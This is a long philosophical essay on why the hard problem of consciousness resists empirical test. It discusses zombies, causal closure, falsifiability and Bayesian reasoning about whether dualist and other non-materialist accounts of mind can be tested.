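# Why the hard problem of consciousness resists empirical test, and whether non-materialist accounts of the mind can be falsified

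## The hard problem and the main accounts of the mind

The hard problem of consciousness is the question of why physical processes, such as brain activity, come with experience at all. The philosopher David Chalmers named it in *Facing Up to the Problem of Consciousness* (1995). Most philosophers who write about it are materialists, who hold that everything, including the mind, is either physical or fixed by the physical facts. A sizeable minority disagree, as Mørch notes in *Non-physicalist Theories of Consciousness* (2023). They hold non-materialist accounts, on which experience or the soul is neither physical nor fixed by the physical facts alone. Views that treat experience as a basic ingredient of the world also count as non-materialist.

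People disagree about whether an experiment could ever show which of these answers is right. Laboratory instruments register physical events, such as electrical signals, blood flow, a finger pressing a button or a voice saying "that hurts". The button press and the words are reports, meaning behaviour from which an experimenter infers what someone experienced. If two accounts imply the same physical events, no instrument can show which is right. Whether an account can be tested therefore depends largely on whether it implies that experience, or a soul, changes anything physical, and if so what, where and by how much.

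### What there is to explain about pain

When someone steps on a nail, the point excites nerve endings in the skin, which excite C-fibres, thin nerve fibres that carry signals of damage towards the spinal cord. The foot jerks up, and the person swears and later tells a friend. Detecting damage, withdrawing the foot and reporting the injury are functions, meaning causal roles in producing behaviour. Biologists explain a function by finding the mechanism that performs it, and they have found a fair amount of the mechanism for pain.

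Phenomenal consciousness, or experience for short, is what it is like to feel pain or see red.

*Pain Perception and Modulation*, a 2025 review, draws a related distinction between nociception, the nervous system's signalling of danger, and pain, which is conscious by definition. Nociception often occurs without awareness, as when it makes people shift posture and so avoid injury. People with phantom limb pain feel pain in a limb they no longer have. According to *The Consciousness of Pain* (2022), researchers have also detected nociceptive signals in patients under anaesthesia, so measuring nerve activity can at most support an inference that someone is in pain.

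The brain of an anaesthetised patient differs physically from that of a waking one in many ways, and neuroscientists can hope to find out which difference goes with pain. The hard problem would remain even if they succeeded, because one could still ask why that activity hurts when it might have felt like a tickle or like nothing.

### From Nagel's bat to the hard problem

In *What Is It Like to Be a Bat?*, the philosopher Thomas Nagel (1974) gave the usual criterion for conscious experience: an organism has conscious mental states if and only if there is something it is like to be that organism. He chose bats because they are mammals, so few people doubt that they have experience, but most of them navigate by sonar, a sense humans lack. A person who tries to imagine hanging upside down in an attic and catching insects by mouth gets only some idea of what it would be like for a person to behave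 as a bat does.

Nagel's deeper worry is about how scientific explanation works. To explain lightning, physicists moved from how it looks to human eyes to a description that a Martian without sight could understand. If we do the same with an experience, we seem to lose what we were trying to explain, because the experience consists entirely of how it is for the subject.

Nagel thought it would be a mistake to conclude that materialism is false. He held that nobody yet has any conception of how it could be true, much as a Greek philosopher before Socrates would not have understood the claim that matter is energy. People can have evidence for things they don't understand. Someone who shuts a caterpillar in a sterile safe and finds a butterfly there weeks later has reason to think the butterfly was once the caterpillar, even without knowing how it changed.

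Levine (1983), in *Materialism and Qualia*, made the complaint more precise by comparing the statement that heat is the motion of molecules with the statement that pain is the firing of C-fibres. Once physicists show how moving molecules make mercury expand and gases rise, little about heat is left to explain, because people ordinarily understood heat as whatever does such things. The firing of C-fibres likewise explains what pain does, but nothing about it seems to fit the feeling of pain better than some other feeling. Levine used the term "explanatory gap" for the apparent failure of any physical description to show why an experience feels as it does.

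One reply is that explanation has to stop somewhere, as it does with the gravitational constant, which physicists accept without deriving it from a deeper law. Levine accepts brute facts among the fundamental quantities of physics, but he finds it odd that consciousness should involve brute facts that arise only in highly organised things like brains.

The gap also makes it hard for materialists to say which physical state pain is. Aliens with hydraulic nervous systems might behave in every way as if they felt what humans feel. They would feel no pain if pain is the firing of C-fibres, but they might if pain is either that firing or the opening of certain valves. Levine could see no evidence that would settle which definition is right, so long as nothing about the firing explains the feeling.

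Chalmers distinguished the easy problems of consciousness from the hard problem. The easy problems include how a brain discriminates between stimuli, integrates information, focuses attention, controls behaviour and reports its own states. He expected them to take a century or two of difficult work. They are easy only in the sense that we know what kind of answer to look for, a mechanism that performs the function.

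Chalmers compares this with explaining the gene. Someone who grants that DNA stores and transmits hereditary information, but complains that nobody has explained how DNA is a gene, has misunderstood the word "gene". Someone who grants the complete story of how a brain detects, integrates and reports damage, and then asks why it hurts, doesn't seem to have misunderstood anything. Chalmers asked the same kind of question about the theories of the time. Francis Crick and Christof Koch had proposed that neural oscillations at 35 to 75 hertz are the basis of consciousness, partly because the oscillations might bind together features, such as colour and shape, that the brain processes separately. Chalmers allowed that they might, but asked why binding should be accompanied by experience.

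Many scientists compare the hard problem to vitalism. Vitalists doubted that physical mechanisms could account for life, and they turned out to be wrong. Chalmers answers that vitalists doubted whether mechanisms could *perform* functions such as reproduction, so discovering the mechanisms settled the matter, whereas the hard problem remains even if we assume all the mechanisms. This is a good reply to anyone who agrees that experience is something over and above functions, but it gives materialists who deny this no reason to change their minds.

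### A gap in explanation and a gap in reality

In *Consciousness and its Place in Nature*, Chalmers (2002) argues that the main objections to materialism all start from a gap in what people can know or deduce (a gap in explanation) and infer a gap in what exists (a gap in reality).

The best-known case is Frank Jackson's story of Mary, who has learned every physical fact about colour vision from inside a black-and-white room. When she first sees something red, she seems to learn a further fact, what red looks like. Another argument starts from zombies, imagined physical duplicates of people that have no experience. Many philosophers find they can conceive of zombies without contradiction. Both arguments need a further step to count against materialism, from the claim that nobody could deduce experience from the physical facts to the claim that experience is something besides those facts.

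Many materialists reject that step. A person could know a great deal about water without being able to work out by reasoning alone that it is H2O, yet water and H2O are the same substance. Pain and a certain brain process might also be one thing known in two ways. Levine's 1983 argument is compatible with this, though he says it makes materialism uncomfortable. His later work has moved away from materialism, according to Closer To Truth's *Levine's Explanatory Gap*. Chalmers objects that an identity between pain and a brain process would have to be a primitive fact, which no further physical knowledge would let anyone deduce, and he sees no other case of this in nature. Other materialists deny that there is even an explanatory gap, or think it will close as science advances.

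### Causal closure and the seven accounts

Causal closure is the claim that every physical event that has a cause has a sufficient physical cause. It therefore allows for quantum events that have no cause. If it is true, nerve signals, chemical transmitters and muscle contractions are together enough to lift a foot off a nail, which leaves no causal role for a non-physical pain.

Some philosophers defend causal closure by appealing to the conservation of energy, since a soul that pushed on the brain would apparently add energy to it. Mørch finds this inconclusive, because a non-physical cause might only return energy it had received earlier. She gives more weight to physiology, where researchers have long studied nerves, muscles and brains closely and found no sign of a non-physical force. This argument extrapolates from a good track record, and the brain is still far from fully mapped. Chalmers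 wrote in 1995 that physical laws already seem to form a closed system. By 2002 he had come to think the argument from physics against a mind that acts on matter was "much too glib", though he still wasn't inclined to accept such a mind.

Materialists argue from closure that pain is physical. Pain makes people pull their feet away, but that movement has a sufficient physical cause, and it would be strange if it always had a second, separate cause that was also sufficient. A few dualists accept both causes, but then non-physical pains must always produce exactly what the brain was about to produce anyway, which Mørch regards as an incredible coincidence. The table shows where seven better-known accounts stand.

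| Account | Is experience physical? | Does it change physical events beyond what physical laws alone would produce? |
|---|---|---|
| Identity theory | Yes. Pain is a particular kind of brain activity. | No. Pain lifts the foot because it is the brain activity that does so. |
| Functionalism | Yes. To be in pain is to be in a state with certain causes and effects, which some physical system realises. | No. The physical system does the work. |
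| Illusionism | There is no experience in the usual sense. Brains misrepresent their own states as having a felt quality. | No. |
| Epiphenomenalism | No. Brain events cause it. | No. Experience causes nothing physical. |
| Interactionist substance dualism | No. It belongs to a mind or soul distinct from the body. | Yes. The mind changes what happens in the brain. |
| Panpsychism | It is fundamental, and even particles may have a simple form of it. | No, in the main version. Experience is the inner nature of the things whose behaviour physics describes. |
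| Idealism | No. Reality is at bottom mental, and physical things depend on experience. | Usually no. Physical laws describe the order among experiences. |

Of the seven accounts, only interactionist dualism has a plain "yes" in the last column, because only it implies that someone who followed every particle in a brain would see something happen that physical laws alone would not have produced. Interactionist dualism doesn't require a soul, since some dualists treat experience as a non-physical property of the brain itself and can still hold that it acts on neurons.

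Identity theorists and functionalists both appeal to causal closure, to the close correlation between mental states and brain states, and to the many once-mysterious things that turned out to be physical. They disagree about creatures built differently from humans. Functionalists want to allow that an insect or a robot could be in pain without C-fibres. Ned Block, a critic of functionalism, imagined the whole population of China jointly carrying out the functional description of pain, and it is hard to believe that the nation would then be in pain.

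Illusionists are materialists who take the explanatory gap as evidence against experience itself. Keith Frankish holds that "phenomenal consciousness, as usually conceived, is illusory" (quoted by a critic in Philosophy Now's *The Illusion of Illusionism*). He argues that if a property resists physical explanation and appears only from one point of view, the simplest conclusion is that it doesn't exist. Chalmers thinks this avoids the question, since experience is what a theory has to explain.

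Epiphenomenalists accept both the case against materialism and causal closure, so they must deny the common-sense view that the feeling of pain makes people pull a foot away. Interactionists keep that view and reject causal closure. Those who believe in a soul often add that a single subject seems to have all of a person's experiences at once, and that a brain, with its many parts, seems to be the wrong sort of thing to be that subject.

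Panpsychists start from Bertrand Russell's point that physicists describe mass by what it does, such as resisting acceleration, and never by what it is in itself. Experience is the one thing people seem to know from the inside, so panpsychists suggest that it may be what all matter is in itself. Mørch compares physics to software and experience to the hardware that runs it. On this view, experience plays a part in causation without changing any physical law. Chalmers thinks the view's most serious problem is explaining how the tiny experiences of particles could add up to one person's pain.

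George Berkeley, the classic idealist, argued that people perceive only their own ideas and can't make sense of matter that nobody perceives. He appealed to God to explain why perceptions are orderly and why, for example, a tree is still there when someone reopens their eyes.

### The dispute in 2026

On 16 September 2026 the magazine *Skeptic* published two articles with opposite titles. Whittenberger (2026), in *The Hard Problem of Consciousness Is a Soluble One*, points to the mental effects of brain damage, alcohol and psychedelics, and finds the evidence for materialism so strong that he can't take its opponents seriously. Shermer (2026), who also doesn't believe in a soul, calls the problem a "known unknowable" in *The Hard Problem of Consciousness Is an Insoluble One*. He argues that a person would have to be a dolphin to know fully what it is like to be one, and nobody can be a dolphin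 and a human at once.

Whittenberger's evidence counts against the view that the mind can function without a brain. It is weak evidence against epiphenomenalism, because epiphenomenalists also expect every change in experience to accompany a change in the brain. Shermer's argument is about knowing another creature's experience from the inside, which Nagel had already said in a footnote was not his point. Someone who steps on a nail knows what that is like without having to become another creature, and can still ask why a brain in that state should feel anything.

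## What makes a hypothesis testable and informative

Identity theorists, epiphenomenalists and interactionists all expect a person who steps on a nail to swear and say that it hurts, so hearing this does not support one view over the others. Philosophers of science have proposed requirements that a hypothesis must meet before an observation can count for or against it. The best known is falsifiability, which requires that at least one possible observation would rule the hypothesis out.

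### Popper on what a theory forbids

The philosopher Karl Popper began thinking in 1919 about what makes a theory scientific. Popper (1962), in *Science; Conjectures and Refutations*, recalled friends who admired the theories of Karl Marx, Sigmund Freud and Alfred Adler because they seemed to explain practically everything. Once his friends had accepted one of these theories, they saw confirmations everywhere. Popper imagined one man who pushes a child into the water to drown it, and another who gives his life trying to save the child. A follower of Freud could explain the crime by repression and the rescue by sublimation. A follower of Adler could say that both men felt inferior and needed to prove themselves. Nothing the two men did could have counted against either theory.

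Einstein's theory of gravity, by contrast, implied that starlight passing close to the Sun would bend by a definite amount, and the astronomers who photographed the solar eclipse of May 1919 could have found that it didn't.

Popper concluded that evidence supports a theory only if the prediction was risky, meaning that someone who didn't know the theory would have expected something else. Conversational Leadership's *Science as Falsification* reproduces his conclusions, among them that "the more a theory forbids, the better it is". He had in mind a link between what a theory forbids and how much it tells people. Someone who forecasts rain in Vienna between three and four tomorrow afternoon rules out far more weather than someone who forecasts rain in Austria this month. "It will either rain or not" rules out nothing and has no content. The more informative forecast is also more likely to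 be wrong, and Popper accepted that the best theories are improbable at the outset. (He was himself a dualist who thought that the mind acts on the brain, so he can't have believed that his criterion disposed of every non-materialist account.)

The essayist Eliezer Yudkowsky (2007), in *Making Beliefs Pay Rent (in Anticipated Experiences)*, applied a similar test to everyday beliefs. He describes two people who argue over whether a tree makes a sound when it falls and nobody hears it. One means vibrations in the air and the other means hearing, so they disagree only about a word. They expect the same thing from a sound recorder left by the tree, and the same traces from any brain they might measure. By contrast, someone who knows the strength of gravity and believes that a building is 120 metres tall can predict that a bowling ball will take about five seconds to fall from the roof. Yudkowsky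 accepts beliefs about things nobody sees, such as the atoms in a brick, if they have consequences for what people do see. He advises asking which experiences a belief rules out, and dropping the belief if there are none.

Yudkowsky's *Mysterious Answers to Mysterious Questions*, also from 2007, criticizes the vitalists, who believed that a special force, élan vital, animated living matter. The physicist Lord Kelvin thought that the influence of life on matter was "infinitely beyond" any science of his day. Yudkowsky objects that someone who explains a moving hand by élan vital can't predict even whether the hand will give off heat or absorb it, and would have given the same explanation if the hand had done something else. He lists four signs of such an answer: it ends curiosity, it has no working parts, its supporters take pride in the mystery, and it leaves the thing as puzzling as before.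 A person who says that the soul moves the hand, without saying which neurons it affects or when, has given this kind of answer.

The same essay describes Friedrich Wöhler's synthesis of urea, a component of urine, as a major blow to vitalism. A reader reasonably objected in the comments that a doctrine compatible with every outcome could hardly have suffered such a blow. Some vitalists predicted that chemists could never make the products of living bodies from lifeless materials, and they turned out to be wrong. Others appealed vaguely to a force and made no prediction that could fail. Whether vitalism is falsifiable therefore depends on which version is meant, and the same is true of belief in a soul.

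### Why predictions need auxiliary assumptions

The physicist Pierre Duhem and the philosopher W. V. Quine pointed out that nobody can test a hypothesis on its own. An astronomer who uses Newton's laws to predict where a planet will appear also relies on premises about the masses of the Sun and the other planets, and about how telescopes work. The extra premises needed to draw a prediction from a hypothesis are called auxiliary assumptions. If the planet appears in the wrong place, logic alone shows only that Newton's laws or at least one of the auxiliary assumptions is false.

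By the 1840s Uranus was clearly not where Newton's laws and the known planets predicted it would be. Urbain Le Verrier and John Couch Adams kept Newton's laws, proposed that there was another planet, and calculated where it would have to be. In 1846 observers in Berlin found Neptune close to Le Verrier's predicted position. Mercury's orbit also differed from predictions, and Le Verrier later tried to explain this by proposing a planet nearer the Sun. Nobody found that planet, and Einstein's general theory of relativity eventually explained the orbit without it.

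The philosopher Imre Lakatos thought cases like these show why it is a mistake to judge a theory by one failed prediction. He looked instead at research programmes, which are series of theories that share a few central claims while scientists adjust the auxiliary assumptions around them. A programme is progressive if the adjustments lead to new predictions and some of these succeed, as they did with Neptune. It is degenerating if its defenders only adjust it to fit what they already know. Ronald Giere, who prefers to look at tests of specific models, notes that Lakatos places the rationality of science in a long historical process. As a result, Lakatos can't say when scientists should give up on a programme, since a degenerating one may always recover.

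Elliott Sober, another philosopher of science, adds that people must have reasons to accept the auxiliary assumptions that don't depend on the hypothesis under test. Otherwise they could make any hypothesis fit any observation by choosing suitable assumptions. For example, believers in intelligent design say that a designer made the flagellum, the whip-like tail that some bacteria use to swim. If they assume that the designer could do anything and wanted flagella above all else, then flagella were certain to exist. But their only evidence that the designer wanted flagella is that they exist.

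In *How not to attack Intelligent Design Creationism* (2010), Boudry, Blancke and Braeckman argue that Sober's condition is too strict because it excludes the only interesting design hypotheses, those on which the designer would want to make something like this world. In *On a Contrastive Criterion of Testability I* (2011), Lutz finds Sober's restrictions partly unjustified and, more seriously, too weak. Sober may not have found the right formal rule, but he has identified a real problem, which is easier to understand in terms of probabilities.

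### Likelihood ratios and expected evidence

Falsifiability is all or nothing, while many hypotheses only make an observation more or less probable. Bayes' theorem, a consequence of the basic rules of probability, covers these cases too. Write H for a hypothesis, K for its rival and E for an observation. Then

P(H given E) / P(K given E) = (P(H) / P(K)) × (P(E given H) / P(E given K))

The left-hand side is the posterior odds, the probability of H relative to K after observing E. The first factor on the right is the prior odds, the same comparison before observing E. The last factor is the likelihood ratio, the probability of E if H is true divided by its probability if K is true. A ratio above 1 favours H, a ratio below 1 favours K, and a ratio of 1 leaves the odds unchanged.

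In *Can Science Test Supernatural Worldviews?* (2007), the neuroscientist Yonatan Fishman applies Bayes' theorem to a devout Christian who has lost an arm and prays for it to grow back. Fishman starts with a probability of 0.5 that the Christian God exists. He gives regrowth a probability of 0.9 if God exists, based on a promise about prayer in Matthew's gospel, and one in 100,000 if God doesn't. Regrowth would raise the probability that God exists to almost 1, and failure to regrow would lower it to about 0.09.

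Before anyone looks at the arm, there is a 0.45 chance of ending up with a probability near 1 and a 0.55 chance of ending up with 0.09. The weighted average is 0.5, the probability Fishman started with. The average expected after a test always equals the starting probability, because anyone who expected to become more confident would already have reason to be. So anyone who would count an outcome as evidence for a soul must count its absence as evidence against one. The amounts can differ greatly, since a surprising success may raise confidence far more than an expected failure lowers it.

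### A mind that changes a neuron's firing

Suppose an interactionist believes that when a person decides to move, the mind changes how often a certain neuron fires. An experimenter compares the neuron's firing rate with the rate that a physical model predicts, and records "up", "down" or "no change". Under the null hypothesis, the mind makes no difference and noise causes the occasional rise or fall. A sharp version of interactionism holds that the mind raises the rate, while a vague version doesn't specify the mind's effect, so all three outcomes are equally likely. The numbers in the table are invented for illustration.

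| Outcome | Null | Sharp | Vague | Likelihood ratio, sharp to null | Likelihood ratio, vague to null |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Up | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.33 | 8 | 3.3 |
| Down | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.33 | 1 | 3.3 |
| No change | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.33 | 0.125 | 0.42 |

Someone who finds interactionism implausible might start with odds of 1 to 100 for either version against the null. If the neuron's rate goes up in three independent trials, the odds for the sharp version rise to 512 to 100, so a sceptic should then think it more likely than not. The odds for the vague version rise only to 37 to 100. Three results of "no change" would lower the odds to about 1 to 50,000 for the sharp version and about 1 to 1,400 for the vague one. Results can support the sharp version more strongly because they can also count more strongly against it, which is Popper's point about risk.

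No outcome in the table has a probability of zero, so strictly speaking no single result falsifies any hypothesis, but the sharp hypothesis is still very easy to test. This is one reason to prefer a criterion like Sober's, which requires testing a hypothesis against a particular rival. In *On a Contrastive Criterion of Testability II*, Lutz (2011) counts the ability to handle probabilistic theories among the attractions of Sober's approach.

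The choice of rival hypothesis matters because an unknown physical influence that also raised the rate with probability 0.8 would score exactly as well as the sharp hypothesis about the mind. *Free will is not a testable hypothesis* makes a parallel point about free choices. Neuroscientists already know of many actions that they can't fully explain, and that has never shown that free will exists. They would need to show that there is no physical cause, and nobody can isolate a living brain from other causes as physicists can isolate a radioactive atom. Results of "up" would refute the claim that the physical model was complete, but to attribute them to a mind, the interactionist would need further predictions that don't also follow from a missing physical cause.

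The same arithmetic applies to auxiliary assumptions. Suppose the experimenter gives a hypothesis about the mind a probability of 0.5, and gives 0.95 to the separate assumption that the electrode is in the right neuron. If both are true, the rate must change. Suppose it stays the same, and that this result was equally likely in every case where at least one of the two is false. The probability of the hypothesis then drops from 0.5 to about 0.05, while that of the electrode assumption drops only from 0.95 to 0.90.

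Sober (2004) discusses a form of holism on which evidence must affect a hypothesis and its auxiliary assumptions in the same way. In this example it doesn't. The experimenter can attribute most of the failure to the hypothesis because she had good independent reasons to trust the electrode. If she had given the electrode assumption a probability of only 0.5, both would have fallen to 0.33, and the hypothesis would have fallen less than it did. This is the practical reason for Sober's condition. Dethier (2018), in *On the Role of Auxiliary Assumptions in the Production of Evidence*, adds that Duhem confused the assumptions needed to derive a prediction with those needed for the prediction to be evidence, and that the second set varies from case to case.

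### Three faults that people call unfalsifiability

Critics who call a hypothesis unfalsifiable may mean that it makes the same predictions as a rival, that it spreads its probability thinly over many possible outcomes, or that its defenders revise it after each result. More data helps with only some of these problems.

A fourth possible hypothesis about the neuron is that the mind is present but physical causes alone determine the firing rate. It gives the outcomes the same probabilities as the null does (0.1, 0.1 and 0.8), so its likelihood ratio against the null is 1 however many trials are run, and no experiment can distinguish the two. Epiphenomenalists are in this position with respect to materialists who agree with them about the physics. "Unfalsifiable" is a slightly misleading word for the fourth hypothesis, because if the rate went up in trial after trial, that would count against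 it as strongly as against the null.

A hypothesis that spreads its probability thinly across possible outcomes, as the vague one does, is still testable, but testing it takes more trials. If the sharp hypothesis is true, a typical trial multiplies its odds against the null by about 4.3, so it takes around five trials to go from even odds to 1,000 to 1. If the vague hypothesis is true, the typical factor is about 1.7, and reaching the same odds takes around fourteen trials. When each trial is a cardiac arrest, needing that many more could make a study impossible.

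The problem with revision is clearest when the interactionist waits for each result before saying what the mind does. When the neuron's firing rate rises, he says that the mind excites the neuron. He would have said that the mind inhibits it if the rate had fallen, and that the mind was idle if the rate had not changed. Each claim, taken by itself, makes the corresponding result certain. The rise has a probability of 1 if the mind excites the neuron and 0.1 under the null, so the data seem to favor excitation by a likelihood ratio of 10.

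But he had three stories ready, and unless he favoured one of them beforehand, each should get only a third of the probability he gave to interactionism. A third of 10 is 3.3, the same score as the vague hypothesis. The same reasoning answers Boudry and colleagues' worry about the designer who loves flagella. People may consider such a designer, as long as they divide the prior probability among that designer and all the others they might have thought of.

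Revising a hypothesis is fine if the new version leads to a risky prediction and its supporters stick to that prediction, as Le Verrier did with Neptune. When critics of intelligent design pointed to badly designed organs, the biochemist Michael Behe, who defends the theory, replied instead that nobody can know the designer's reasons. Boudry and colleagues agree that this makes his theory immune to the objection, but they blame the theory's defenders. Behe could have specified what the designer intended, even if the designer was supernatural.

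### What follows from being unfalsifiable

A hypothesis can be true even if no observation could count against it. For example, Julius Caesar had either an even or an odd number of hairs on his head when he crossed the Rubicon, so one of those two hypotheses is true, although nobody will ever find out which.

The logical positivists of the 1920s and 1930s held that a statement which isn't true or false by definition is meaningful only if observation could verify it. No finite number of observations can verify that all copper conducts electricity, so this verification criterion seemed to make scientific laws meaningless. A. J. Ayer proposed a weaker version, which required only that a statement help to imply some observation when combined with other premises. But any statement can meet that requirement. "The soul is green" passes if one adds the premise "if the soul is green, this neuron will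 fire". The verification criterion also seems to fail its own test, since it isn't true by definition and no observation verifies it. Popper never offered falsifiability as a test of meaning. He used it to distinguish science from non-science, and he thought some non-scientific ideas were worth discussing.

Some claims matter even if they predict nothing an instrument could detect. Suppose two theories agree about every movement and nerve signal in a patient under anaesthesia, but only one implies that the patient is in agony. A surgeon has good reason to care which is true. Yudkowsky's test can't settle which theory is true, but it does imply that more readings of the same kind won't settle it either.

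A commenter in *But why do beliefs need to pay rent in anticipated experiences?* defends beliefs on other grounds, such as comfort, popularity and getting things done. These may be reasons to hold a belief, but not to think it true.

Observations can't support a hypothesis that no observation could count against, because a result can raise a hypothesis's probability only if a different result would have lowered it. Anyone who holds such a hypothesis has to argue for it in another way, such as from its simplicity or from a theory that has already been tested. Fishman mentions the idea that there are countless other universes nobody could ever observe, which some physicists take seriously because it follows from theories of the early universe that have evidence behind them. Chalmers and Nagel likewise rest their case on what they say a physical explanation leaves out, and don't claim that an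 experiment has contradicted what materialists expected.

### Can scientists test supernatural claims at all?

In 2005, US federal judge John E. Jones ruled against teaching intelligent design as an alternative to evolution in biology classes in Dover, Pennsylvania. One of his reasons was that science by definition admits only natural explanations. The National Academy of Sciences had taken the same view in 1998, and Eugenie Scott, who ran an organisation that defends the teaching of evolution, wrote that science "neither confirms nor rejects" the supernatural. If they are right, scientists cannot test claims about an immaterial soul, however definite those claims are.

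The rule that scientists should appeal only to natural causes is called methodological naturalism. Ruse (2005), in *Methodological Naturalism Under Attack*, treats it as a working assumption that doesn't commit anyone to the view that nature is all there is. Boudry and colleagues also accept the rule, but on different grounds from Jones and Scott. They think scientists are right to look for natural causes because natural explanations have repeatedly succeeded and supernatural ones have not, and that strong enough evidence could overturn the rule. They compare it to the 1775 decision of the Royal Academy of Sciences in Paris to stop examining designs for perpetual motion machines. The academicians had seen enough failures to stop wasting their time on new designs, but they had not proved that such machines are impossible.

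Some philosophers defend the stricter view by definition. Robert Pennock, a philosopher who testified at the Dover trial, argued that if scientists could understand a power by natural means, it wouldn't be supernatural. Boudry and colleagues reply that this makes the rule empty. If someone found good evidence of a designer outside the known universe, Pennock would have to call the designer natural, and believers would have little reason to object. Koperski, in *Two Bad Ways to Attack Intelligent Design and Two Good Ones* (2008), criticises Pennock's testimony for relying on claims about science that others had already rejected.

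Another worry is that experiments would become pointless if spirits might interfere with them. The biologist Richard Lewontin wrote that "if one miracle can occur, there is no limit". In reply, Boudry and colleagues ask us to suppose that trials showed prayer helps the sick, but only if the Catholic Church has sanctioned the prayer and a priest has baptised the patient. Physicists would have to rethink the conservation of energy, but the effect would be regular and limited, and most laboratories could carry on as before. Lewontin is right that a spirit that interfered enough would make science impossible, but that is no reason to believe that no such spirit exists.

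Scott's own argument was that whatever scientists observe, an all-powerful creator could have wanted it that way. This holds if people say nothing else about the creator. Some earthly hypotheses also fit any observation, such as the hypothesis that the garden has elves who vanish whenever anyone looks. But most believers say much more about God than that he is all-powerful, and most dualists likewise say more about the soul.

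Both Fishman and Boudry et al. cite a trial of 1,802 coronary bypass patients, published in 2006 by Herbert Benson and others. Patients for whom strangers prayed recovered no better than the others, and those who knew that people were praying for them did slightly worse. The trial could have found that prayer helped, and religious people would surely have taken notice if it had. The result counts against the claim that such prayers help patients like these by more than a small amount, but hardly at all against belief in a God who doesn't take part in trials.

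Fishman's amputee example shows how much a result can depend on one auxiliary assumption. He lowers the probability that God exists from 0.5 to 0.09 by assuming that God, if real, would almost certainly restore the arm. A Christian who reads the gospel differently might put that chance at 0.01, and then the missing arm lowers the probability only to 0.497. Fishman's estimate has some independent support, since Christians had the text long before anyone ran the calculation. But many of them don't read it as he does, and adding more amputees won't settle the disagreement, because it applies equally to each case.

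Fishman and Boudry and colleagues have the stronger argument on the general question. If a soul raises a neuron's firing rate by a stated amount, an experimenter can look for the rise without first deciding whether to call the soul natural. Whether the result would persuade anyone is a separate question. *Free will is not a testable hypothesis* argues that testability depends on the assumptions the two sides share, so the same experiment can settle a question for one pair of opponents but not for another. Even predicting people's choices from earlier brain activity with 80 or 90 per cent accuracy would change few minds about free will, because believers can attribute the choices that were not predicted to free will and sceptics can attribute them to undiscovered causes.

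## The zombie twin: accounts of mind that leave physics unchanged

Philosophers usually use zombies to discuss accounts of mind that agree about everything physical. A zombie is physically identical to a person but has no experience. If a woman stepped on a nail, her zombie twin would have the same C-fibres firing at the same moments and would swear just as loudly, but it wouldn't feel any pain. Philosophers disagree about whether zombies are possible, though few people, if any, believe they exist. If zombies are possible, materialism seems to be false.

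### From conceivable zombies to the case against materialism

*Describing zombies* recounts the four-step argument Chalmers made in his 1996 book *The Conscious Mind*: our world contains conscious experiences; a world physically identical to ours but without them is logically possible; facts about experience are therefore additional to the physical facts; and so materialism is false. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Zombies* gives the simplest form of the usual argument for the second step: zombies are conceivable, whatever is conceivable is possible, and so zombies are possible.

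The philosopher Saul Kripke illustrated the relevant sense of "possible" by imagining that God has just created the whole physical universe and asking whether he must do anything more before people can feel pain. A materialist must say no. A dualist can say that God still had to add a law linking brain states to experience, and that he could have left it out. The dualist may well agree that, given that law, nobody will ever meet a zombie.

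"Conceivable" must also be taken strictly, to mean that no reasoning, however good, could rule zombies out. Being able to suppose that they exist is not enough, because someone who understands circles and ratios can also suppose that pi is a ratio of two whole numbers, which a proof rules out. Chalmers says he can find no contradiction in the description of a zombie. He also asks readers to imagine replacing someone's neurons with a crowd of tiny people, each using a phone to pass on one neuron's signals. Whether this system would feel anything seems to be an open question. If it is, it is unclear why putting the neurons back would settle it.

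In reply, *Zombies! Zombies?* (Yudkowsky, 2008) points out that failing to see a contradiction is weak evidence that there isn't one. Even with simple logical formulas, it can be extremely hard to tell whether a long list of conditions can all be true together. The philosopher Daniel Dennett thinks people who claim to imagine zombies have underestimated the task. He holds that experience is a large collection of informational capacities, and that a physical duplicate would have all of them. This is a good objection if he is right about what experience is, but his opponents deny that he is.

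Robert Kirk's objection assumes less. People attend to their pains, remember them and compare them with yesterday's, all of which involves cause and effect. If zombies are conceivable, Kirk argues, then so is a world where experience has no effects, and people in that world could do none of these things with their experiences. Chalmers answers that people are directly acquainted with their experiences, and that this relation doesn't depend on causation. *Robert Kirk's Attempted Intellectual Filicide* (Sepetyi, 2021) discusses Kirk's later attempt to show that zombies are incoherent. The title refers to his own use of zombies against materialism in 1974.

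Many materialists grant that zombies are conceivable but deny that this makes them possible, much as people can conceive of water that isn't H2O. Chalmers replies that these people are conceiving of something possible, such as a planet whose lakes contain another clear liquid, and are wrong only in calling it water. He thinks nobody can redescribe the zombie case this way, because anything that feels like pain is pain. He allows one exception for Russellian monism, his name for panpsychism and similar views on which experience comes from the inner nature of matter. On such a view, a creature that copied a person's physical structure without that inner nature would not be a full duplicate. Some people count Russellian monism as a kind of materialism, so the last step of the argument depends partly on what "physical" means.

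Other materialists try to explain why zombies seem possible when they aren't. They say people think about their own experiences using special concepts, acquired by having those experiences, that aren't logically connected to the concepts of physics even when both refer to the same thing. Chalmers replies with a dilemma about whatever feature of human thinking is supposed to explain why zombies seem possible. If a physical duplicate could conceivably lack that feature, then it needs a physical explanation as much as experience does. If a duplicate couldn't lack it, then zombies have it too, and it can't explain why people know about experience and zombies don't. *Leaving the Dream Behind* (Murillo-Lara, 2023) rejects the second half, arguing that Chalmers misunderstands why zombies can't be in our position.

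Perhaps the most awkward objection, described by Frankish and others, involves anti-zombies. An anti-zombie is a duplicate of a person whose physical make-up is enough by itself to make it conscious. Anti-zombies also seem conceivable, so if everything conceivable is possible, they are possible. But zombies and anti-zombies can't both be possible, because the same physical facts would then be both enough for experience and not enough. Chalmers's best reply is to deny that anti-zombies are conceivable. Each side must then say that the other's creature contains a hidden contradiction, and neither has found a contradiction that the other accepts.

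### Why no instrument can tell the twins apart

Suppose doctors could examine the woman and her zombie twin side by side. They could use scanners, electrodes, blood tests and a long interview. The twins are physically identical by definition, so every reading and every answer would be the same, and the likelihood ratio would stay at 1. (Some theorists have tried to turn this sort of reasoning into formal proofs about what experiments can distinguish.)

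Accepting that zombies are possible does not make a view untestable. Chalmers points out in *Imagination, Indexicality, and Intensions* that an interactionist can accept it too. She can imagine a world where the physical events that minds cause in our world happen without any cause, and the people there would be zombies. In our world, an experimenter could still look for neurons that fire when physical laws alone would not make them fire. Such experiments can't test an account that adds the claim that experience never changes what physical laws alone would produce.

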